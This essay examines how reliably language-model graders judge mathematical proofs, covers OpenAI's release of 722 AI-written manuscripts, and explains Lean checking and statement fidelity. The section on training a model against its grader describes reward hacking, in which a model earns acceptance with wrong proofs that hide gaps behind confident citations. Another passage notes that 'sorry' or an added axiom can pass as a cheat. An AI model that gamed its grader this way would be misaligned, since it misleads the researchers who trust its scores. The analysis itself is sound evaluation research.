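A mark out of seven doesn't show whether the grader found the actual mistake. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, therefore collected expert verdicts on every step. They chose 80 olympiad problems from 2024 onward and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answer them, which gave 200 usable answers with 1,860 steps. Expert annotators and reviewers spent over 500 hours checking the answers. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked support, or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right.

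A grader that accepted everything would therefore agree with the experts on 58% of steps. To avoid rewarding this, Pandit and colleagues use balanced F1. Let t be the share of right steps that the grader accepts and n the share of wrong steps that it rejects. Then

balanced F1 = 2tn / (t + n)

This is the harmonic mean of t and n, which is low if either of them is low. A grader that accepts every proof has t = 100% and n = 0%, so it scores 0. A grader that flips a coin scores 50. Balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of t and n, would be 50 for both graders.

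GPT-5 did best of the 29 graders, with a balanced F1 of 85.8 on single steps and 89.5 on whole answers, which count as correct only if every step is correct. Finding the first wrong step was harder, and GPT-5 scored 69.7 on that task. At the other end, Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced F1 of 18.4 and a balanced accuracy of 54.3 on single steps. Together, these two scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and rejected only about 10% of wrong ones. The weaker graders generally failed by accepting nearly everything.

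More thinking time improved grading. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rose from 61.5 to 74.6 when Pandit and colleagues switched it from low to high reasoning effort. Majority voting did not help. A smaller version of the model, run up to 16 times at low effort, scored about the same as a single run. A vote can remove random slips, but if most runs miss the same error, the majority will miss it too. The strongest graders also did better when asked to judge every step instead of directly finding the first mistake. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first mistake from 52.5 to 62.8.

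Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the answers grade their own work. On most problems, each model graded a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a grader that accepts every step will be right about the same share of steps as the model wrote correctly. To do better, a grader only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

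### University mathematics

Olympiad proofs need clever ideas but little background knowledge. Two 2026 benchmarks use university material instead, where a proof can rely on many more theorems.

In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) asked five models to prove 272 results from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, a score that allows a gap in explaining a fine point but no error in reasoning. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

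DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest any model grader came to the experts' overall pass rate. It accepted 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and rejected 12.3% of those they passed, so it gave the wrong verdict on about a fifth of all proofs. Most of these errors canceled out in the overall rate, because false accepts raised it by about 13 points and false rejects lowered it by about 8. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider their strongest grader, accepted 38.0% of the failed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%.

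One proof in abstract algebra had to show that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged, but it assumed this in its argument. An expert gave the proof 0.5. All seven model graders missed the circular argument, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 gave the proof full marks.

The errors also varied by subject. Llama 4 Maverick's average mark in combinatorics was 0.36 too high, while DeepSeek-V3's in complex analysis was 0.14 too low. In complex analysis, the experts accepted proofs that left out routine steps, but some graders required those steps. Changing the rubric hardly affected how well GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts', which was 0.69 when the rubric allowed standard graduate theorems and 0.67 when it penalized using them without proof. This fits with ProofBench, where the improvement came from having a marking scheme at all.

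*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 888 model-written proofs, for problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from those that a minor correction would fix. A grader had to give both a verdict and its reasons. A second model then compared those reasons with the experts' analysis. This task is simpler than grading a proof, and the second model agreed with human assessors on it 96.7% of the time.

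The best balanced F1 under this rule was 65.1, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, followed by GPT-5.5 at 64.9. When only verdicts counted, GPT-5.5 led with 76.0. It rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but gave sufficiently accurate reasons for rejecting only 55% of all the invalid proofs. Inaccurate reasons are a problem for a mathematician who uses the report to repair a proof, though not for a benchmark that needs only a pass rate.

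These proofs were harder to grade than a random sample. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model check each candidate proof several times and kept only those that got mixed verdicts, which removed the obviously good or bad ones.

They also trained their own grader, starting from that smaller model. They used about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs, and rewarded sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. The final version checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. On 94 proofs held out of training, its verdicts reached a balanced F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

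Requiring every check to accept a proof can catch subtle flaws that a majority vote would miss. If eight independent checks each have a one in five chance of detecting a flaw, a majority will almost never reject the proof, but the chance that at least one check detects the flaw is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. The actual improvement was smaller. The share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 81% to 79%. The checks therefore probably miss many of the same flaws.

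### Research proofs

Far fewer expert verdicts exist for research proofs. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 AI-written proofs of First Proof's February problems, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The invalid ones include OpenAI's proof for Problem 2.

Sun's grader splits a proof into steps and tries to write out each one in more detail. For every step, it lists the earlier statements the step uses, the outside theorems it needs, and the routine background. It can mark a step as verified only if each outside theorem has a proof or a precise source and applies in this context. To mark a step as flawed, it must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference and confirm the problem on a second look. It accepts the proof if every step is verified, and rejects it after a confirmed flaw or five rounds in a row without progress.

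In each of three trials, this grader rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. GPT-5.4 with a single prompt rejected an average of 7.7 invalid proofs and accepted 8.3 valid ones. A simpler method, in which the same underlying model read one sentence at a time without the bookkeeping, got 9 of each right. Both the simpler and full methods therefore judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The bookkeeping removed one false accept but added one false reject, which is a good trade on hard questions, where most answers are wrong.

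The three rejected valid proofs relied on conventions that specialists don't write down. The grader rejected a proof for Problem 10 because a matrix in the problem could have zeros on its diagonal, which would make a later division impossible. The formal definition allows this, but experts assume that the matrices used in practice have positive diagonals. A human referee from the field would not have rejected the proof for this.

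None of this is strong evidence of reliability. With zero false accepts in ten, the Wilson interval for the true rate still extends to about 28%. Sun picked most of the invalid proofs because experts had identified unambiguous errors in them, so the sample lacks borderline cases. The problems and the experts' comments were also public. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed exposure to First Proof material, but found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could classify all 21 proofs correctly when simply told to look for flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model had learned from that material.

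This table shows some of the error rates from the university and research tests, counting verdicts only:

| Proofs | Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| University courses (Gonzalez and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| University and doctoral exams (Kong and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |
| Same | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
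| Same | GPT-5.5 | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| Same, 94 proofs only | Kong and colleagues' trained grader | 15.0% | 20.6% |
| Research (Sun) | GPT-5.4, single prompt | 23% | 24% |
| Same | Step-by-step grader | 0% | 27% |

The rows use different proofs and standards, so they don't measure how much harder grading gets from one level to the next. It does seem to get harder, since GPT-5 scored 89.5 on whole olympiad answers in 2025 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 76.0 on the university proofs, though part of that drop comes from how Kong and colleagues selected the proofs. In research proofs, the mistake may lie in a cited theorem that the grader doesn't know well. New results also usually lack a reference solution or marking scheme, and having either one made every grader on ProofBench more accurate.

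### Why graders accept wrong proofs

A grader rejects a proof only if it finds a flaw, so it accepts flawed proofs when it misses their errors. Weak graders miss most flaws and therefore accept nearly every proof.

The kinds of errors that model graders miss fit this explanation. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs. About two thirds of these had errors of reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and another fifth were structurally incomplete. A missing case leaves no false sentence for the grader to notice. In one Hard2Verify answer, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. The experts pointed out the missing case, but an open-weight grader, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step. It also accepted a general claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown for only one input.

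A marking scheme helps because it lists what a proof should contain. Without a marking scheme or other added material, o3 gave the weakest ProofBench proofs, which experts had marked from 0 to 2, an average of 1.7 marks too many. It gave the best proofs slightly lower marks than it did with the added material. Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader without this help can't judge how far a proof has progressed toward a solution.

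On 31 exam problems that Kong and colleagues used to test both proof writing and grading, the models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models). But the strongest models were often too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the full test, 94 of them for harmless things such as a conventional omission or unusual notation. As models improve, their grading errors may therefore be split more evenly between accepting invalid proofs and rejecting valid ones.

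### Cheap graders can favor some models

The best graders are expensive to run on a whole benchmark. For *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) built ProofRank, which compares correct proofs by qualities such as conciseness. They had to remove incorrect proofs first, and estimated that using GPT-5.4 for this would cost about $4,800, or over $12,000 with all their extra experiments. They tried three cheaper graders on proof problems: Grok 4.1 Fast, gpt-oss-120b, and OPC-R1-8B, a small model trained to judge proofs. All were either too inaccurate or significantly biased in favor of certain models.

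This kind of bias is worse for a benchmark than uniform leniency because it can change the ranking of models. Suppose two models each prove 40% of the problems, and the grader rejects 10% of correct proofs from both. If it accepts 10% of the first model's incorrect proofs and 30% of the second's, their scores will be 42% and 54%, a gap due entirely to the grader.

On ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 marks too many on average but gave o3's proofs 0.09 too few, an advantage of 1.5 marks out of 7. DeepSeek-R1 also overmarked its own proofs, but o3 undermarked its own, so graders don't always favor themselves. A proof's style may also matter. On Hard2Verify, both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's answers.

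Petrov and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing 382 competition problems with a known final answer. gpt-oss-120b compares each solution's final answer with the key, then checks that the written argument is complete. On 200 sampled solutions, this procedure and GPT-5.4 disagreed 17 times. The team settled those cases by hand and found that the procedure had wrongly accepted ten solutions and wrongly rejected three, for an accuracy of 93.5%. OPC-R1-8B reached 71.5% on the same solutions. The procedure's true accuracy may be a little lower than 93.5%, because nobody rechecked the 183 solutions on which both methods agreed. The procedure can't be used on problems without a final answer, where a grader is most needed.

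### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

If researchers know how often a grader errs, they can estimate a model's true success rate from the share of its proofs that the grader accepts. With p for the true rate, a for the false accept rate and r for the false reject rate, as before,

observed rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Solving for p gives

true rate = (observed rate − a) / (1 − r − a)

Suppose a grader accepts 40% of a model's proofs, and that it accepts 20% of incorrect proofs and rejects 10% of correct ones. The true share of correct proofs is then (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.20/0.70, or about 29%. Out of 1,000 proofs, about 286 would be correct. The grader would accept about 257 of those and about 143 of the 714 incorrect ones, for a total of 400.

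With DeepSeek-V3's figures from QEDBench, the formula gives (0.722 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.123 − 0.396), or 67.8%, almost exactly the experts' 67.7%. This match only confirms the arithmetic, because the error rates come from the same proofs as the pass rate. The formula is useful when researchers measure the error rates on a sample that experts have marked and then apply them to proofs that no expert has read.

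That step requires good estimates. If the 20% false accept rate in the example came from 50 wrong proofs, its margin of error would be about 11 points either way, and the corrected rate could be from 15% to 38%. Grading thousands more proofs with the same grader wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the expert-marked sample. The problem gets worse as a and r grow. When they add to 1, the grader accepts right and wrong proofs equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

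The error rates must also hold for the new proofs, but often they don't. Kong and colleagues' trained grader accepted only 2.2% of the proofs that gpt-oss-120b wrote for doctoral exam problems. With the grader's measured error rates of 15.0% and 20.6%, the formula gives a true rate of about −20%, which is impossible. The grader must have rejected far more than 85% of the wrong proofs, presumably because they were easier to recognize as wrong than the difficult ones Kong and colleagues had selected to measure its error rates. For a model with a middling score, the same mismatch would produce a plausible but wrong estimate.

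Separate error rates for each graded model and subject would help correct the scores, since model graders' errors vary across both. But each rate needs its own sample of expert marks, so every added correction reduces the amount of expert marking that a model grader saves.

### Training a model against its grader

The correction fails most seriously when developers have trained a model using the grader's verdicts as the reward. This training makes accepted proofs more common, whether or not they are right. The model can increase its reward by solving more problems or by writing wrong proofs that the grader tends to accept, such as ones that replace the hard step with a confident citation. On a problem the model can't solve, only a wrong proof can increase its reward.

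Suppose the model from the example goes through such training and still proves only 29% of the problems, but the grader now accepts 60% of its wrong proofs instead of 20%. The grader will then accept 69% of all the model's proofs. The correction still uses the old false accept rate, so it gives (0.69 − 0.20)/0.70, or 70%. The score has risen from 40% to 69% and the corrected score from 29% to 70%, although the model solves no more problems than before.

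Ma and colleagues tested a milder form of this pressure. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, had experts mark all 464, and then let each grader pick the best proof for each problem. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 marks, close to the 4.62 that perfect choices would have earned. Picks by a grader that gave only right-or-wrong verdicts averaged 2.48, partly because it couldn't rank the proofs it accepted. ProofGrader's picks kept improving as the number of candidates grew to 16, but some methods that compared proofs in pairs began to choose worse ones. The experiment shows that ProofGrader can choose well among 16 proofs from a model that wasn't trained to get high marks from it. Such training applies much more pressure and changes the proofs the model writes.

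Using a different grader for the final score gives some protection, but both graders may miss the same errors, just as all seven QEDBench graders missed the same circular argument. Having experts read a random sample of the trained model's proofs is safer. In the example, they would find that only three in eight of the accepted proofs are correct. First Proof's referees needed between half and three quarters of a day per report. At that pace, a sample of 50 research proofs with one referee each would take 25 to 38 working days.

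## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and computer-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model. Two referees per manuscript would need a total of 722 to 1,083 working days at First Proof's pace of half to three quarters of a day per report. That estimate is low, because First Proof limits answers to 12 pages and some of these manuscripts run to almost 200. OpenAI also supplied formal proofs in Lean for many of the results, which a computer can check without a referee.

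OpenAI had already done this on a smaller scale. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from 1 August, presented results on ten long-standing problems, such as how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space. OpenAI's model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the document has 249 pages, and OpenAI wrote that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.

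OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per problem, and remarked that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. The October release included such a count.

### The October release

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts cover 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. They found complete Lean proofs for 42%, or about 156 problems. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general claim, which usually takes longer to check than a single example.

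OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

One exception to OpenAI's standard procedure is a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where the other zeros could lie. The new proof rules out any zero with real part above 7/8. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes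 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who thought that a human would get an "instant Fields Medal" for the proof.

### Withdrawals, repairs and later checks

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier research. These 17 cases are a minimum, because few people could have read more than a handful of the manuscripts in four days.

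The withdrawals also illustrate a risk in publishing so many connected papers at once. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. This proof depends on two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either fails, so does the 62-page proof, however carefully a referee has read it.

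A closer check of some OpenAI preprints found many more mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes tests of OSVerify, an AI system that referees proofs written in ordinary prose. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision, so most of the mistakes probably resembled the ones that First Proof's referees sent back for repair.

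OSVerify also found a fatal error in another AI-assisted proof that three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex had missed. That fits the earlier evidence that model graders can miss the same flaw repeatedly. But these are case studies, so we can't use them to estimate how often OSVerify itself passes a wrong proof.

The results without Lean proofs are the most doubtful. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes a warning from OpenAI's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." OpenAI promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them, and other groups have started writing the missing ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, counted 121 problems related to theoretical computer science, of which 22 still lacked a complete Lean proof. Their harness, running on openly available DeepSeek models, completed the proofs for three of the 22. One of the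 three required about a hundred auxiliary claims, each formally proved.

By that count, 82% of these problems had complete Lean proofs, compared with 42% of the whole release. OpenAI may have added proofs in the meantime, and some fields are easier to formalize because Lean's libraries already contain the definitions they need.

Much of the other follow-up work involves reading rather than checking. *What the Machine Invented*, for example, surveys 38 of the problem families for reusable ideas, but its author did not run any of the Lean files.

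### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains both a mathematical statement and its proof. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for every natural number n, there is a number k such that n + n = 2k. The second line is the proof, which uses n as the value of k and then cites `Nat.two_mul`, a library theorem that 2n = n + n. The ending `.symm` swaps the two sides of that equation.

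A small program called the kernel works out what the second line proves and compares it with the first. If the author had given n + 1 as the value of k, the kernel would have required a proof that n + n = 2(n + 1). The cited theorem does not prove this, so Lean would have rejected the file.

The kernel checks every step of a long proof the same way, whether a person or a model wrote it. Fluent writing does not help a proof pass, and neither does citing a nonexistent theorem. A wrong sign at line 140 of a calculation, which a tired referee might miss, would normally stop the proof from compiling.

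People still have to check what a Lean proof assumes. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. An author can also declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics relies on three standard axioms. A short command lists every axiom a theorem uses, including any hidden `sorry`, so a reader can catch a crude cheat in seconds.

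An author may legitimately add an axiom, such as a large published theorem that nobody has formalized yet, but the new result is then only as reliable as that theorem and the author's wording of it. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research papers, lists these "megatheorems" separately. The kernel has checked every formalization in the collection, but according to the site, people still need to verify the wording of the cited megatheorems and whether the formal statements match the papers.

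### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. This is the problem of statement fidelity.

The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. A correct formal version is that for every natural number N there is a natural number p such that p is greater than N, and both p and p + 2 are prime. If a model wrote "if" instead of "and", the statement would become that for every N there is a p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. This version is trivially true, because p = 0 is never greater than N, and a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, even if the theorem were still named `twin_primes`.

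Definitions can cause the same problem. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, because the result has to be a natural number. An author who writes a − b = 0 to mean that a and b are equal also includes every case in which a is smaller than b.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that formalized 20 research papers. Four experts in mathematical optimization compared 494 Lean statements with the original papers and judged 473 (95.7%) faithful. Lean had accepted the other 21 with no missing proofs. The reviewers looked for mistakes such as unsupported extra assumptions, which make a theorem easier to prove by restricting its scope.

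Chen and colleagues had a much lower success rate when they tested statements without first proving them. Nearly all of their system's formal statements for 143 computer-science problems compiled, but only about 57% to 62% were faithful to the original problems, depending on the underlying model. The Paper2Lean reviewers looked at statements only after they had been proved, which probably explains part of the difference. A badly translated statement is often false, so the attempt to prove it fails and someone has to look at it again.

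People make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand and reviewed the results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, which the team confirmed and fixed. In another seven papers, the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. A word-for-word translation of those seven would have been unprovable, so a faithful translator sometimes has to correct the source.

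As a rough guess, if the roughly 156 complete Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release had unfaithful statements as often as Paper2Lean's, about seven would prove something other than the intended theorem. At the Annals team's rate before its AI audit, about 34 would. OpenAI may well have done better than either, since a paper's main theorem gets more attention than its lemmas. But when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

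### How researchers test statement fidelity

The most direct test is for experts to compare the Lean statement, and every new definition it uses, with the source. This is far less work than refereeing the proof. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of the zeta-function result from October is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for error. An outside programmer also repeated the Lean check of that result. But a paper that introduces a dozen new concepts may need pages of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change the theorem.

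It takes less work to prove small facts about the definitions. Someone who has defined "prime" in Lean can prove that 2 and 3 are prime and that 4 is not. Proving that at least one example satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions guards against a theorem that is true only because nothing satisfies them. The proof itself can also reveal a mistake. For example, the one-line proof of the faulty twin prime statement never uses any property of primes.

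If a trusted Lean version of the statement already exists, a program can check a new version by trying to prove each from the other. Chen and colleagues describe one such method, BEq+, and note that it can fail just because the program didn't find a proof. It can also wrongly succeed, because a prover strong enough to prove both statements outright can "derive" either from the other without using it, even if they are about different things. A program that compares two theorems therefore has to be limited to simple steps.

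Another method, Shadow-Bench, splits the claim into several auxiliary statements. For example, the theorem that every equation of some type has exactly one solution could be split into the statements that each equation has at least one solution and that each has at most one. The formal version must imply both statements, and together they must imply the formal version. If the formal version omits uniqueness, it fails to imply the second statement, and that failure shows what is missing.

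When no trusted version exists, researchers can have two language models each compare the Lean statement with the source, and accept it only if both find that it matches. As with model graders, the two models may share blind spots, but comparing statements is easier than grading a proof. The Annals audit is encouraging, since users had reported no further mistakes after the team fixed the ones the models found.

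Keeping formal statements faithful to the original mathematics also takes continuing maintenance. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for wrong translations by early October 2026. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) makes reviewing Lean statements a benchmark task.

### From the Kepler conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians turned to formal proofs partly because some proofs had become too long for referees to check. In 1611, Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the pyramid used to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with important contributions from Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer code and data.

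The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify the proof. The journal still published it in 2005.

Hales had meanwhile started a project to write a complete formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. A large team finished it in August 2014, using the proof systems HOL Light and Isabelle. While reorganizing the argument for the formal proof, Hales and several colleagues also published a list of errors in the original text, none of which invalidated the proof. The referees' judgment that they were 99% certain had been sensible, but the complete check came 16 years after Hales announced his proof.

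In 2026, AI systems produced formal versions of several other famous proofs, including those of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof of the classification takes up about 15,000 pages across many papers. Mathematicians announced that it was complete in the early 1980s, but it had a gap in the case of quasithin groups, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004.

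In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *ProofVMM* (2026), a guide to auditing Lean proofs, cites two rounds of checks. On 21 November, the organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library issued a joint statement on the proof. Three days later, another group published an independent kernel replay covering 175,187 modules and an audit of the theorem statement. A replay runs the finished proof through the kernel again, so nobody has to trust the files or the computer of the person who released it.

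OpenAI's October manuscript had shown that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part above 7/8. The new proof also implies this, because it puts the real part of every such zero at 1/2.

The statements of these three theorems take very different amounts of reading to check. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. The definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's library takes only a few lines: if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to give it one, so the definition excludes that point.) The classification is harder to state because it lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions. Someone has to check the definition of every group on the list, including the largest exception, the Monster, which has about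 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

### What the release measures as a benchmark

OpenAI did not present its October release as a benchmark, but many readers took the numbers as a measure of what the model can do. The score depends on what counts as a success:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

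All three rates also depend on the list of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A company can raise or lower such a rate by choosing easier or harder problems, so two rates are comparable only if the lists are. Leech and colleagues also use a list that OpenAI did not choose, an AI-generated ranking of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. The release has apparent proofs of 90 of them, or 18%, though the value of this comparison depends on whether the ranking is sensible.

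With 4,000 problems, even a review that rarely accepts wrong proofs could let many through. Suppose the model had written a proof for every problem, and 300 were right. If OpenAI's review had accepted all of the right proofs and just 2% of the 3,700 wrong ones, it would have published 374 results, of which 74, or about one in five, were wrong. The true share would be lower if the model gave up on many problems instead of writing wrong proofs, as it may have, but outsiders can't calculate it without the number of rejected drafts. A complete Lean proof largely removes this worry because the kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof, so the remaining errors are in the statement.

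The release's biggest weakness is repeatability. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Nobody outside the company can run the model, so outsiders can't check whether it would solve the same problems again or whether a different prompt would have worked better. It is also hard to test later models on the same problems, for the same reason that First Proof needs new problems for every round.

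Anyone with a computer can check the individual proofs by running the Lean files, without trusting OpenAI, the model or the prompt. This is an advantage over most AI companies' reports of their own results. The release is therefore strong evidence that the model can solve some very hard problems, but readers can infer little from it about how often the model would solve a new one.

### Whether a proof needs a human reader

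Many mathematicians objected to the release for reasons mostly unrelated to correctness. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. TechSpot also reports that an independent advisory group, which OpenAI had helped assemble, asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but continued testing, arguing that evaluating its internal models helps it develop tools for mathematicians and scientists sooner.

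This disagreement is older than language models. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it and using it in other work, and that a written proof is not enough by itself. Each use is another chance to notice a mistake. In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese group obtained contradictory results in topology. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's error. Opinion shifted toward the American result only when a third group obtained another proof that supported it.

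They were criticizing the formal verification of computer programs. They expected such proofs to be so long and dull that nobody would read them, explain them or reuse their ideas, so the process that makes mathematics reliable would never begin. They also pointed out that people can describe what they want a program to do only informally, so no formal proof can show that the formal specification matches what they want. This is essentially the problem of statement fidelity, and the 21 unfaithful statements in Paper2Lean show that they were right to worry about it.

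The Kepler conjecture is the best reply to the rest of their argument about reliability. Twelve experts spent years checking the proof and gave up, so the social process failed. Mathematicians also took about 20 years to close the gap in the classification of finite simple groups, and they overlooked missing assumptions in seven of the 50 theorems from the *Annals*. A program checks a proof just as reliably on page 14,000 as at the start. Formal proofs still rely partly on the social process. Thousands of people use the Lean kernel and its library, so many people could notice a bad definition or a bug, and specialists can concentrate on the few lines that state the theorem.

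This reply concerns only whether a theorem is true. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also valued what people learn from a proof, and knowing that a kernel accepted a proof doesn't explain why the theorem holds. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston similarly described human understanding as the goal of mathematics. On that view, a benchmark that counts correct proofs measures only part of mathematical ability, even if the count is reliable.

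Formalization can help with understanding, though. In 2020, Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a difficult proof of his that he wasn't completely sure about. They confirmed the main part within about six months, and Scholze said the work had taught him what made the argument succeed. Chen and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale, as their system sometimes replaced a construction from the original proof with a simpler one. They give the example of an argument that needs a number at least as large as each of two nonnegative numbers, A and B. The original used the larger of the two, but the system used A + B + 1 so that simple arithmetic could handle the remaining steps.

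People can also learn from a proof that an AI system found. In May 2026, OpenAI released a model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. By August, less than three months later, OpenAI could list five papers by other researchers that built on it, including one that disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had this kind of reuse in mind.

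The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Mathematicians will need a much shorter account to learn why the hypothesis is true, and Lean's kernel can't check whether that account explains anything.

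## Unsolved problems used as test questions

OpenAI chose its own list of open problems and ran the tests in private, but other research groups have started to use open problems as public test questions. A model can't have memorized the answer to an open problem because nobody has written it down. A correct answer is also valuable in itself. An open problem needs no secrecy until somebody solves it, whereas First Proof has to keep its solutions secret and replace its problems after every round.

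The drawback of unsolved problems is that they have no answer key, and the grader doesn't even know whether a right answer exists. Three projects deal with this differently. Epoch AI accepts only problems for which a program can test a proposed solution. UQ, a project led from Stanford University, takes unanswered questions on many subjects, has language models screen the answers, and asks experts to judge the ones that pass. A study of randomly chosen conjectures has a model audit the proofs. Some of the model's verdicts are probably wrong, but the study gives a better idea of how models do on conjectures that nobody hand-picked.

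### Solutions that a program can test

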